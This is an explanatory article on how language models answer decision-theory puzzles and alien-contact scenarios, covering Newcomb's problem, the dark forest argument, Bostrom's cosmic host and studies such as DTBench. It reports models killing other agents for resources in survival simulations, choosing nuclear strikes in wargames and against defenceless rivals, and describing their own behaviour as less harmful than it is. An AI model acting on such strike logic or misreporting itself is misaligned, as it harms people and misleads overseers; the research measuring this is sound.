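# How language models reason about aliens, simulations and multiverse-wide cooperation

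## What are cosmic-scale scenarios, and what does it take to reason about them?

A cosmic-scale scenario is a decision problem whose outcome depends on alien civilisations, on beings who may be running our world as a simulation, or on agents elsewhere in a very large universe or multiverse. Researchers have begun to give these problems to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to study the models' answers and what influences them.

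In one cosmic-scale scenario, a civilisation picks up signs of technology around another star and cannot tell whether the builders are friendly. It must decide whether to reply, stay silent or strike first, and the dark forest argument favours hiding or striking. A second scenario might start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which gives some reason to think that our world could be a simulation. If its operators plan to stop the run once we build a superintelligence, should we hold off building one? A third scenario involves distant strangers whom a civilisation cannot reach. Should it spend part of its resources on what they value, on the grounds that strangers who reason as it does will then do the same for it? Proponents call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

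*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) groups all of these scenarios under one concept, the "cosmic host", which is the entity or set of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because any one of several things would provide one: a simulator, an infinite or immensely large universe, other universes, a deity, or a superintelligence that humans build. He argues that the host may have norms, that we would have prudential and moral reasons to respect them, and that we should therefore design any superintelligence to be "a good cosmic citizen".

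The argument also covers regions that the host cannot physically reach. Suppose a powerful civilisation cares how people on an inaccessible planet behave. It can model those people and use the model's behaviour to decide how to treat something they care about in a place it controls. If the people on the planet work this out and act accordingly, the civilisation has influenced them without sending a signal. Writers on the subject call this coordination acausal because it relies on each side reasoning about the other, without any contact.

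The stakes in such problems are enormous, often the whole future of a civilisation. There is also no feedback. A civilisation that cooperates with unreachable strangers, for example, never learns whether they cooperated back. The conclusions also depend on assumptions that few people have examined. Bostrom's case that a host exists gets stronger with each separate way for it to exist, but his practical advice needs every step to hold. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay on his paper, highlights assumptions about what would motivate an advanced AI, whether aliens are rational and expansionary, and whether very different minds would come to think alike. It arranges the steps as a six-rung ladder, ending with the claim that a superintelligence could discover what the host prefers. A reader who gives each rung an 80% chance, supposing the rungs below it hold, should give the whole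 ladder about 26%. With stakes this large, 26% would be plenty to act on, and arguably so would 1%, which is why the arguments still have some influence on people who doubt them.

Much of the reasoning also depends on whether a choice matters only because of what it causes.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory scores an act by its expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is if one performs the act. Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret that probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next will too, but it doesn't cause the next to land heads. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts what an act is evidence for, even if the act doesn't cause it, and so recommends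 the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only an act's effects and holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence.

The two usually agree. The physicist William Newcomb devised a case where they don't, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version with a predictor who has been right 99% of the time. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left. Should the agent take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing")?

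A follower of EDT treats her own choice as evidence about the prediction:

- One-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000, a slip.)
- Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

She takes one box. A follower of CDT takes both, reasoning that the money is either there or not. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p.

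With these sums, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. That threshold depends on the size of the prize. Brian Tomasik suggests replacing the million with $1,001. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing is then worth $990.99 and two-boxing $1,010.01, so EDT recommends two-boxing. It would favour one-boxing only if the predictor were right more than 99.95% of the time. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a post about putting decision puzzles to seven language models, uses this variant to check whether a model one-boxes on principle or because a million dollars is tempting.

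One-boxers argue against CDT by pointing out that they end up rich. Defenders of CDT reply that the problem rewards irrationality, because someone who takes one box and finds $1 million would have had $1,000 more by taking both, even if the predictor never errs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them concede that a rational person who saw the problem coming would cultivate a disposition to one-box, but they insist that the act itself is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the test seems fair to them because the predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision.

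### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Newcomb's predictor is an artificial figure, but the same structure appears whenever an agent faces someone who reasons as it does. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent plays against a copy of itself. A research note, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, states it for a language model that plays against another run of the same model, with these payoffs:

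| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1 | −1 |
| **You defect** | 2 | 0 |

A player who cooperates in effect gives up one point so that her twin gets two. If she follows CDT, she reasons that her move cannot affect her twin's and that defecting earns her one point more whatever the twin does, so she defects. If the twin reasons the same way, both get nothing, although each would have gotten one point if both had cooperated.

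For a follower of EDT, the answer depends on how closely the two players' choices are correlated. Let q be the probability that the twin makes the same move, whichever move that is. Cooperating is then worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1, and defecting is worth q × 0 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − 2q. Cooperating is better when 2q − 1 > 2 − 2q, or q > 3/4.

That threshold shows what the puzzle demands of anyone who applies it beyond the laboratory. Two runs of one model on one prompt share everything except the randomness in how the model picks its words, so there is good reason to put q high. Nobody knows q for a human civilisation and an alien one. A shared interest in cooperation doesn't settle it either: at q = 0.6, with this payoff table, EDT recommends defecting. (The calculation changes when there are a great many distant agents, which is where ECL comes in.)

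Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, also recommends cooperation, but for a different reason. An agent following FDT treats her choice as the output of a procedure, and asks which output would have the best results given that the same procedure also runs elsewhere. In the twin dilemma, both players run the procedure, so they either both cooperate or both defect. Mutual cooperation is better for her, so she cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor in effect runs the same procedure to predict her choice, so she takes one box.

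The three theories differ in one place in the mathematics. Let V be the value of the outcome and a the act:

- EDT maximises E(V | a), the expected value given the news that one does a.
- CDT maximises E(V | do(a)). The operator "do" sets the act to a and updates only what lies causally downstream of it.
- FDT maximises E(V | do(F = a)), where F is the output of the agent's decision procedure. Changing F changes everything that depends on that output, including a twin's move or a predictor's forecast.

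A puzzle about smoking separates FDT from EDT. In an imaginary world, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Read naively, EDT advises against smoking because choosing to smoke would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT both permit smoking because it doesn't cause the cancer and the lesion, unlike a twin or a predictor, isn't running or modelling anyone's reasoning. Some defenders of EDT say that it permits smoking too, since an agent who has noticed her own craving already has that evidence and learns nothing more from her choice. The same dispute applies to distant agents, because a resemblance between us and an alien civilisation might be like that between twins or might be a mere correlation like the lesion's, and the theories disagree about whether a mere correlation should matter.

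*On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's critical review, traces FDT to the intuition that rationality should be measured by how well an agent fares, and rejects that intuition. The reviewer holds that taking both boxes is rational even when both are transparent, although almost everyone who irrationally takes only one ends up with a million. FDT is also hard to apply, because one needs to know which other events depend on the output of one's procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares describe working this out from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The dependence is given in the puzzle about an exact twin, but it is most of what one would want to know about a civilisation in another universe.

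Updateless decision theory (UDT) is an older theory related to FDT. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) first described it, using a program that chooses its output by working out what would follow from each option across every world it cares about. One of his examples is a coin toss known as counterfactual mugging. If the coin lands heads, a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like a pure loss, and followers of both CDT and EDT refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, accordingly defines the theory as choosing the policy, a mapping from observations to actions, that looks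 best by the beliefs one held before observing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they too prefer to formulate FDT in terms of policies.

The policy view suits language models rather well. Suppose a model and its twin each cooperate with probability c, and the two runs are otherwise independent. With the payoffs above, the model's average score is exactly c, so the best policy is always to cooperate, even though defecting would have scored one point more in any single run.

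### What counts as a model's "view"?

Reports that a model "favours EDT" or "would defer to aliens" may be based on different kinds of evidence. The model may have given a stated answer to a direct question, such as which decision theory is correct. It may have made a scenario choice, picking an option in a story about a civilisation that has to decide. Or it may have acted in a task where it had tools and its choice had consequences.

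Economists distinguish stated preferences from revealed ones. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models in *Alignment Revisited*, counting choices in concrete, detailed scenarios as revealed preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that a model told it controls a runaway trolley is still only answering a hypothetical question. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one they had picked. Most cosmic-scale scenarios can't be tested this strictly, because researchers can't give a model a real alien civilisation to interact with. The twin dilemma is an exception, because the other player can be a real second run of the model and the points can count in training.

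Models' stated answers are a poor guide to their actions, at least for the more ordinary behaviour that researchers have been able to measure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would drop a correct answer under pressure, lie, misuse a tool and so on, then compared the predictions with the models' behaviour on nine evaluations. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at +0.04, where 0 is no relation and 1 is perfect. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to +0.24. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at +0.28. The predictions seem to reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave and little special self-knowledge. The models also reported less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves.

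Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, got a somewhat better result with everyday work. They asked 14 models to describe their own habits on 23 points, such as when they ask the user a question, and watched them carry out 86 tasks. The habit a model reported most often matched the one it showed most often in 50.9% of cases, compared with 33.3% for guessing. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that human raters agreed fairly well with an AI judge on how guarded each model was, but the models' own reports of guardedness correlated with the human ratings at −0.14.

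*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) provides some contrary evidence that models' statements about a specific behaviour do predict that behaviour when the statement is still in the model's context during the task. This may reflect a real disposition, or models may tend to follow an intention they have just written down. In the second case, the effect wouldn't help a user who asks a model about simulators in one conversation and gives it work in another.

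Even how well a model's stated values match its choices in scenarios depends on how one asks. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values in the abstract and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When they let models answer "depends" or "equal preference" about the abstract values, and excluded those replies, the rank correlation for one large Llama model rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When they allowed the same replies in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because so few definite choices were left. "It depends" is a natural reply to a question about unseen aliens, so a test that forbids it may elicit an opinion the model doesn't otherwise have.

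### Where the answers come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict an enormous body of text, which includes people's arguments about aliens and predictors and their writing about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) show in *Alignment Pretraining* that the writing about AI can affect a model's behaviour. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and later training weakened the effect without erasing it. It is a reasonable guess that text about decision theory works the same way. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* gives this as one possible reason why all seven models took one box in Newcomb's problem, since people who write about the problem online may favour one-boxing. Another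 is that human raters, whose judgements developers use in later training, reward answers that sound thoughtful and cooperative.

Later training can change a model's stated answers without anyone intending it. The Kimi research note describes training Kimi K2.6 to make choices in twin prisoner's dilemmas, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring outputs more likely. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. Other training barely changes what a model does. Song and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on records of Claude Opus 5 at work, and its working habits did not become significantly closer to Claude's.

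The prompt, the text a model receives along with the question, can also affect its answers. It may include a constitution, which is a written statement of values. Developers also use constitutions in training, as Anthropic does with Claude. A model's baseline is the set of answers it gives without a constitution in the prompt, and its steerability is how much adding one changes those answers. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, an exploratory study with 30 scenarios based on science fiction and myth, found that steerability varied widely between models. A constitution that assigned 90% credence to the cosmic host raised the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro chose the host-aligned option from 18% to 35%. The same text changed Claude Opus 4.6's rate by 3 percentage points, or roughly one scenario in thirty.

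Prompts affect actions just as unevenly. When Song and colleagues instructed the small Gemma model to adopt its rarest behaviours, its heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 3% of tasks to 97%, but the requested way of handling missing information stayed at 1.6%. Reminding a model of its stated values doesn't close the gap between those values and its choices either. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking of values into its prompt before the dilemmas, and for many models, including the whole Claude family, the match between ranking and choices got worse.

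Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is an unreliable guide to the model's real view, because it may not reflect what drives the answer and often contains several views. In one example from the Kimi research note, the untrained model plays a market trader who must hold or slash its price against a copy of itself. It first writes that slashing is better whatever the copy does, which is CDT's argument. It then writes that the copy will reason identically, questions this, returns to it, raises the possibility of random differences between the two runs, and finally holds its price. A reader who quoted only one paragraph could assign the model to either theory, depending on which one they chose.

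Single answers also mislead because models sample their words at random and can answer the same question differently each time. The Kimi researchers asked the model whether it sided with EDT or CDT, given that LessWrong users mostly one-box. Before training, it chose EDT and spoke of the forum with respect. After an early training run, it chose CDT and called the users "wannabe rationalists". Training seemed to have made the model more hostile to the whole community. The researchers then collected about 1,000 answers each from the untrained model and the final trained model. The share choosing CDT rose from 11.8% before training to 25.4% after, but the untrained model also made many hostile remarks when it chose CDT. Training had changed how often the model chose CDT, while the apparent change in attitude was mostly due to which two answers the researchers had read first.

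The constitution study usually used three runs, which is only slightly better than one, because a model evenly split between two options has a one-in-four chance of giving the same answer all three times.

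## What do models say about conflict with extraterrestrials?

The dark forest argument takes its name from a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. The novel compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters who shoot anyone they come across. If the comparison holds, any aliens are either hiding or have already been killed. That would explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of aliens in a galaxy with billions of planets.

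### The case for striking first

The argument appeals only to self-interest and doesn't require anyone to be malicious. As Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, and other writers present it, it rests on roughly four premises:

- Civilisations want to survive, and they share a universe with finite resources, so their interests can collide.
- No civilisation can be sure what another intends. Messages take years or centuries to arrive, and they may be lies. Each side also knows that the other has the same worry about it.
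- Technology can advance in sudden leaps. A neighbour that looks primitive in light that left it a thousand years ago may be the stronger side by now.
- Attack is easier than defence. A one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light would carry the energy of 3.3 gigatons of TNT, according to Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, or about half of the world's nuclear arsenal.

A civilisation that accepts all four should hide, and should destroy any neighbour it finds before that neighbour can destroy it.

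Naudé models conflict with extraterrestrials as a game in which Earth broadcasts a signal and an alien civilisation picks it up. The aliens can reply, stay silent or strike. The payoffs guarantee that striking is their best move, because destroying Earth has a positive value for them, while replying and staying silent are both worth zero. A fairer calculation would include the possible downsides of striking.

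Suppose a strike is certain to remove the neighbour. Let h be the chance that the neighbour would otherwise attack, L the loss if someone attacks, c the cost of the strike itself, and e the chance that the strike reveals the striker to a third party that then destroys it. Striking pays when

h·L > c + e·L

If h = 0.1, L = 100 and c = 5, leaving the neighbour alone has an expected loss of 10. If e = 0.1, striking has an expected loss of 5 + 10 = 15, so it is the worse choice. If e = 0.02, the expected loss from striking falls to 5 + 2 = 7. Striking is better only when e is below 0.05, and nobody can tell whether the true value is that low.

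Dividing by L gives h − e > c/L. When the loss is the end of a civilisation, L is so large that c hardly matters, and the question is whether the neighbour is more dangerous than the onlookers. High stakes alone don't justify a first strike, because striking also risks the same loss, though people sometimes defend a first strike by saying that the stakes are too high to take chances.

### Objections

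The strike may fail. Korhonen compares the argument to American debates early in the Cold War. In 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. The plan followed the logic of the dark forest, but the United States didn't act on it, largely because some Soviet weapons would have survived to retaliate. Korhonen thinks aliens would face the same difficulty. They would have no reason to destroy a neighbour that could never threaten them, and a neighbour that could threaten them might survive the strike and retaliate. In the example with e = 0.02, striking is better by only 3 points. If a failed strike always brings retaliation that loses the attacker 100 points, a 3% chance of failure cancels the advantage.

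Korhonen adds that a friendly message might be bait, sent by a strong civilisation to find out who attacks. A paranoid listener would have to consider this before attacking, so Korhonen regards sending messages as fairly low-risk. He worries more about starships, since any fast probe can also be used as a weapon.

Third parties complicate the argument further. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments of the decision and found that ten assume a known set of players. He considers a civilisation that can never be sure it has detected everyone nearby. In one example, the neighbour is a known aggressor that will attack every round and nearly always succeed. If nobody else intervenes, the civilisation survives for an expected 2.63 rounds out of three if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking remains the better choice, whatever else the civilisation believes,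 as long as it puts the chance of an unseen party getting involved at 44.5% or less. Above that, the better choice depends on what the unseen party would do. The threshold drops to 3.9% when the game has two hundred further rounds. Dam's result doesn't favour peace, because an unseen party might also punish restraint, but a general case for striking first needs some assumption about civilisations that nobody has observed.

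Other writers think h is lower than the argument suggests. Dam cites Jebari and Asker, who argued in 2024 that finding one civilisation nearby would be evidence of many more, and hence of something that stops them from attacking each other. The philosopher Steven Firth, whose argument Universe Today covers in *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity*, points out that we would know a good deal about any civilisation we met, because it would have evolved under the same physics and needed cooperation to develop technology. He also stresses what both sides could gain from contact, which the inequality leaves out. If peaceful contact were worth only 4 points, a civilisation that is 90% sure its neighbour is harmless would give up an expected 3.6 points by striking, which is more than the 3-point advantage of striking.

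These objections are weaker against the advice to hide, because staying silent takes little effort and a civilisation can do it without being sure that anyone is hostile. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of methods for detecting alien technology, cites game-theoretic work that recommends staying undetected. Humans have nonetheless sent occasional deliberate messages since 1962, when the first went to Venus. Some supporters of messaging argue that aliens may be waiting for us to speak first.

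### Simulated civilisations

*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024; last revised 2025) describes CosmoAgent, a system that puts language models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) in charge of civilisations. Most of the civilisations have names from science fiction, such as the Klingons and the Vulcans, but Earth is also one of them.

Each civilisation has five resources: military capability, technology, production, consumption and storage. In every round, the model picks one of three worldviews (militarism, pacifism or isolationism) and writes a five-by-five matrix that multiplies the resources to give the next round's values. Only the diagonal entries can be non-zero, so the model in effect chooses five growth rates. Each rate must normally be between 1.0 and 2.5, and their sum can be at most 9. A model that has discovered another civilisation also chooses an action towards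 it. A second model, the "secretary", checks that the decision follows the rules and fits the worldview. After three rejections, the civilisation keeps its previous worldview and matrix.

In a simulation by Xue and colleagues, militarist civilisations attacked weaker neighbours. Their prompt describes a dark forest universe and includes the line "we must strike first, or we will be eliminated", and Xue and colleagues call the behaviour "hard-coded". Because the militarists were instructed to strike first, the simulation can't support the paper's conclusion that it backs Stephen Hawking's warning against broadcasting our location.

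The numbers in the rules also favour attackers. An annihilation war succeeds if the attacker has at least twice the target's military capability, and the winner takes half of the target's other resources. A civilisation that starts cooperating must keep its military growth factor below 1.6 that round, while one that mobilises for war can reach 3.5. Since 3.5 / 1.6 is about 2.2, a militarist that starts level with a cooperator can be certain of victory after one round. According to the prompt, such a war exposes the attacker to the whole galaxy and may invite retaliation. This risk is the e in the inequality, and the prompt gives no probability for it.

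The isolationist civilisations were more surprising. They watched their neighbours for a while and then made friendly approaches to those that seemed harmless. Xue and colleagues interpret this as a subtle strategy of selective cooperation. But the prompt requires a model that has found another civilisation to express friendliness, start cooperating, reject cooperation or launch a war of annihilation. Staying silent, the obvious choice for an isolationist, isn't on the list. (At least one militarist answered "Do Nothing" anyway.)

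Another experiment delayed the information that civilisations received about each other. Militarists, who declared war at once without a delay, still attacked weaker neighbours directly but now built up their forces before attacking equal or stronger ones. The delay changed 62% of the public actions of GPT-4's militarists and 37% of those of GPT-3.5's. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the paper gives no figure for how often two runs without a delay would differ. The prompt doesn't explicitly call for caution towards strong neighbours, so this caution is better evidence than the wars of what the models themselves contributed.

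*LLM Agentic Simulation for Exploring the Emergence and Evolution of Civilization*, a Georgia Tech student project by Fan, Pai and colleagues, is weaker evidence. Four model-run civilisations repeatedly chose between survival, expansion, concealment and pre-emptive attack. Concealment became the usual choice, and alliances were rare and fragile. The students had given each civilisation a personality, such as that of a militarised state or a cooperative federation, and had built dark forest assumptions into the environment. They checked the results by reading transcripts and reported no statistics on how often each strategy occurred.

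Models can become aggressive without militarist instructions. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents in a simulated world where they used up energy and died when it ran out, but didn't instruct them to survive. The agents shared resources when there was plenty, but several models killed other agents for resources, with attack rates above 80% under the most extreme conditions. This fits the premise about finite resources, although the agents lived close together and could see the agents they attacked.

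### Conversations about the cosmic host

The exploratory study that tested constitutions on 30 scenarios also recorded models discussing Bostrom's cosmic host paper, where they could talk about aliens more freely. In eight conversations, two copies of the same model talked to each other after reading the paper or a summary of it. In four more, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took turns as a panel. A moderator asked questions in some panels, and one panel ran for 20 rounds without questions. Some panels also had a constitution in the prompt that gave the cosmic host a 10% or 90% chance of existing. The conversations total 448 turns.

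The models tended to advise humanity not to broadcast or expand aggressively, and to develop internally before contacting anyone. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both argued against sending messages to aliens and against claiming as much of space as possible.

Gemini worried that Bostrom's proposal to build a superintelligence that is a good cosmic citizen could fail if developers trained it in a simulated universe where civilisations cooperate, then released it into a real one where the first to strike wins. The superintelligence would reveal its location by proposing a trade deal, and something would destroy it. Gemini said Bostrom is betting humanity's future on the hypothesis that "the universe is a polite society". Gemini also made the good point that prudence towards nearby aliens might call for different behaviour from cooperation with civilisations that can never reach us to attack,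 such as those in other universes, and that one AI might be unable to do both.

The models did not all agree on restraint. Two copies of Gemini that had read a summary of the paper settled on a strategy they called the "Submarine". Two copies that had the full text never agreed. One defended being visible, like a lighthouse, and the other preferred to stay inconspicuous, like moss. With so few transcripts, it's hard to know whether the longer text caused the disagreement or whether it was chance. In the unmoderated panel, the models discussed the dark forest only in short bursts before returning to how humans should govern AI.

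Caution is also the easy answer for the models to give, because they had just read a case for respecting powerful strangers and developers train them to sound careful. A model gives up nothing by advising humanity to keep quiet, and that advice fits almost any view of aliens. Whether to attack a neighbouring civilisation after finding it is a harder question, and the best evidence on how models would answer it comes from simulated wars between humans.

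### Comparison with nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

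At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated a lesser attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a minimal one. Models didn't reliably keep the peace when playing copies of themselves. Two copies of Claude finished their war in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without moving beyond nuclear signalling.

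Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

Models look much more restrained in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight models to recommend an option to a real country in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The study varied the country and the wording and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

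*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) contains the closest match to a dark forest strike. The model advises a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over a resource. The opponent has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate, and no third party is watching. Touchent ran each model 30 times per language in each of three scenarios. In the mildest, the country is already certain to win without launching. In English, GPT-5.2 and three other models launched every time in that scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 never launched.

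All three studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results:

| Study | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long crisis with a nuclear-armed rival | 64% of games (tactical weapons) |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single recommendation to a real country | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Single strike on a defenceless rival | 100% of runs in English |

The figures aren't directly comparable, since a long game gives a model many chances to use a weapon. Touchent also told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and presented the decision as a board game because several models had refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. The range is still far too wide to say that GPT-5.2 has a general tendency, either to strike or to hold back, that would carry over to conflict with aliens.

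The instability of the answers probably does carry over to conflict with extraterrestrials. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet's launch rate in the mildest scenario fell from 40% in English to zero in Japanese. In the English runs, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 where its reasoning used moral language, compared with 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The effect of deadlines may carry over too, because the premise about sudden technological leaps gives a civilisation a similar reason to act before its neighbour becomes too strong. A scenario that stresses this premise might get more aggressive answers than one that stresses the distance between the stars.

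The escalation rates in Payne's games don't transfer to conflict with aliens. In the games, each side knew who its rival was, saw its moves every turn and could lose territory by waiting. A civilisation that detects a signal from another star has none of that information and usually loses little by waiting. Models advising real countries can also draw on those countries' known policies, whereas aliens have no published policies. In a small follow-up by Jensen and colleagues, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

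The same follow-up let models reject all the listed options, and in 14 of 24 arms-control answers they did, each time proposing conditional cooperation. A menu that offers only hiding, striking and replying could likewise miss what a model would otherwise recommend, such as watching the neighbour for another century. A better test would include that option, give the model the numbers from the inequality, and change only the chance of exposure, from 0.02 to 0.1. A model weighing the risks should be less likely to recommend striking at the higher chance, whereas one repeating the novel, or following its training in caution, would probably give the same answer both times.

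## Which decision theory do models favour?

A model's advice about unreachable aliens depends partly on whether its reasoning considers what a choice is evidence of, as well as what it causes. Researchers can test this with puzzles that don't involve aliens. Much of what they know comes from DTBench, a question set that the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues first published in 2024.

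### Understanding a theory and agreeing with it

DTBench now has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence of what similar agents do. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Oesterheld wrote most of the questions and a second expert checked every answer.

The set contains 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. A capability question, such as what CDT would recommend in a given scenario, has a correct answer whether or not CDT is a good theory. Experts disagree about how to answer attitude questions, such as whether one should take one box in Newcomb's problem, or which theory the model agrees with more. A commenter on *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a post from June 2025, asked a model both kinds of question. It correctly answered that a follower of CDT takes both boxes, but when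 he asked what it would do itself, it fairly consistently recommended taking one.

Some attitude questions also measure other things. One describes an AI assistant that notices that a programmer's code will train an agent to follow CDT more than EDT, and asks whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but a model could easily say no for reasons unrelated to decision theory.

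The 2024 paper found that models that understood decision theory better were more likely to one-box, as were models that scored higher on two measures of general ability, MMLU (a broad exam) and Chatbot Arena (where people vote for the better of two answers). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, again reports a link between understanding and attitude in recent Claude models. When Anthropic had the models spend more computation on a question, they understood the theories better and agreed with EDT more often.

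The capability questions have since become too easy for the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 got 98% of them right. Random guessing scores 40%.

A thesis from the University of Latvia, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās* ("Decision-theoretic behaviour of large language models in Newcomb-like problems"), found that models' understanding of the two theories was much less even. They answered 93.8% of the questions about EDT correctly but only 48.7% of those about CDT. The thesis used 64 problems that systematically varied the type of puzzle, the subject matter and the payoffs, and collected 5,760 answers from 15 models. On average, the models supported EDT 84% of the time.

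Such a gap could appear if models sometimes gave the EDT answer whichever theory the question was about. A model that always did so would get every EDT question right and miss every CDT question on which the theories disagree. It would also appear to favour EDT, even without understanding the case against it. This may explain some of the 84%, but it can't explain the preference in the strongest models, because on DTBench the models that were best at identifying what CDT recommends also rejected CDT most often.

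### The survey of seven models

DTBench gives a score but doesn't show how firmly a model holds its view or what would change it. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a blog post, tested seven models on several puzzles in early 2026: Grok 4, Gemini 3, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-Max, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models were first asked for their "personal answers" to Newcomb's problem and the Sleeping Beauty problem, with a confidence for each. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem.

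In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

"Halfers" answer one half, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake up. "Thirders" answer one third, because if the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, about 500 of the roughly 1,500 awakenings would follow heads. All seven models were thirders. Thirder reasoning also favours hypotheses on which more observers are in one's position, so it matters for questions about simulations and very large universes.

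Being a thirder fits badly with one of the reasons for taking one box. Suppose that every time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins $10 if the coin landed tails and loses $30 if it landed heads. If she always accepts, she wins $20 on tails, because she bets twice, and loses $30 on heads. That is an average loss of $5 per experiment. But consider how she would evaluate the bet on waking:

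- A thirder who follows EDT gives tails a probability of 2/3 and treats her choice as evidence that she chooses the same way at her other awakening. Accepting is worth 2/3 × $20 − 1/3 × $30 = $3.33, so she accepts.
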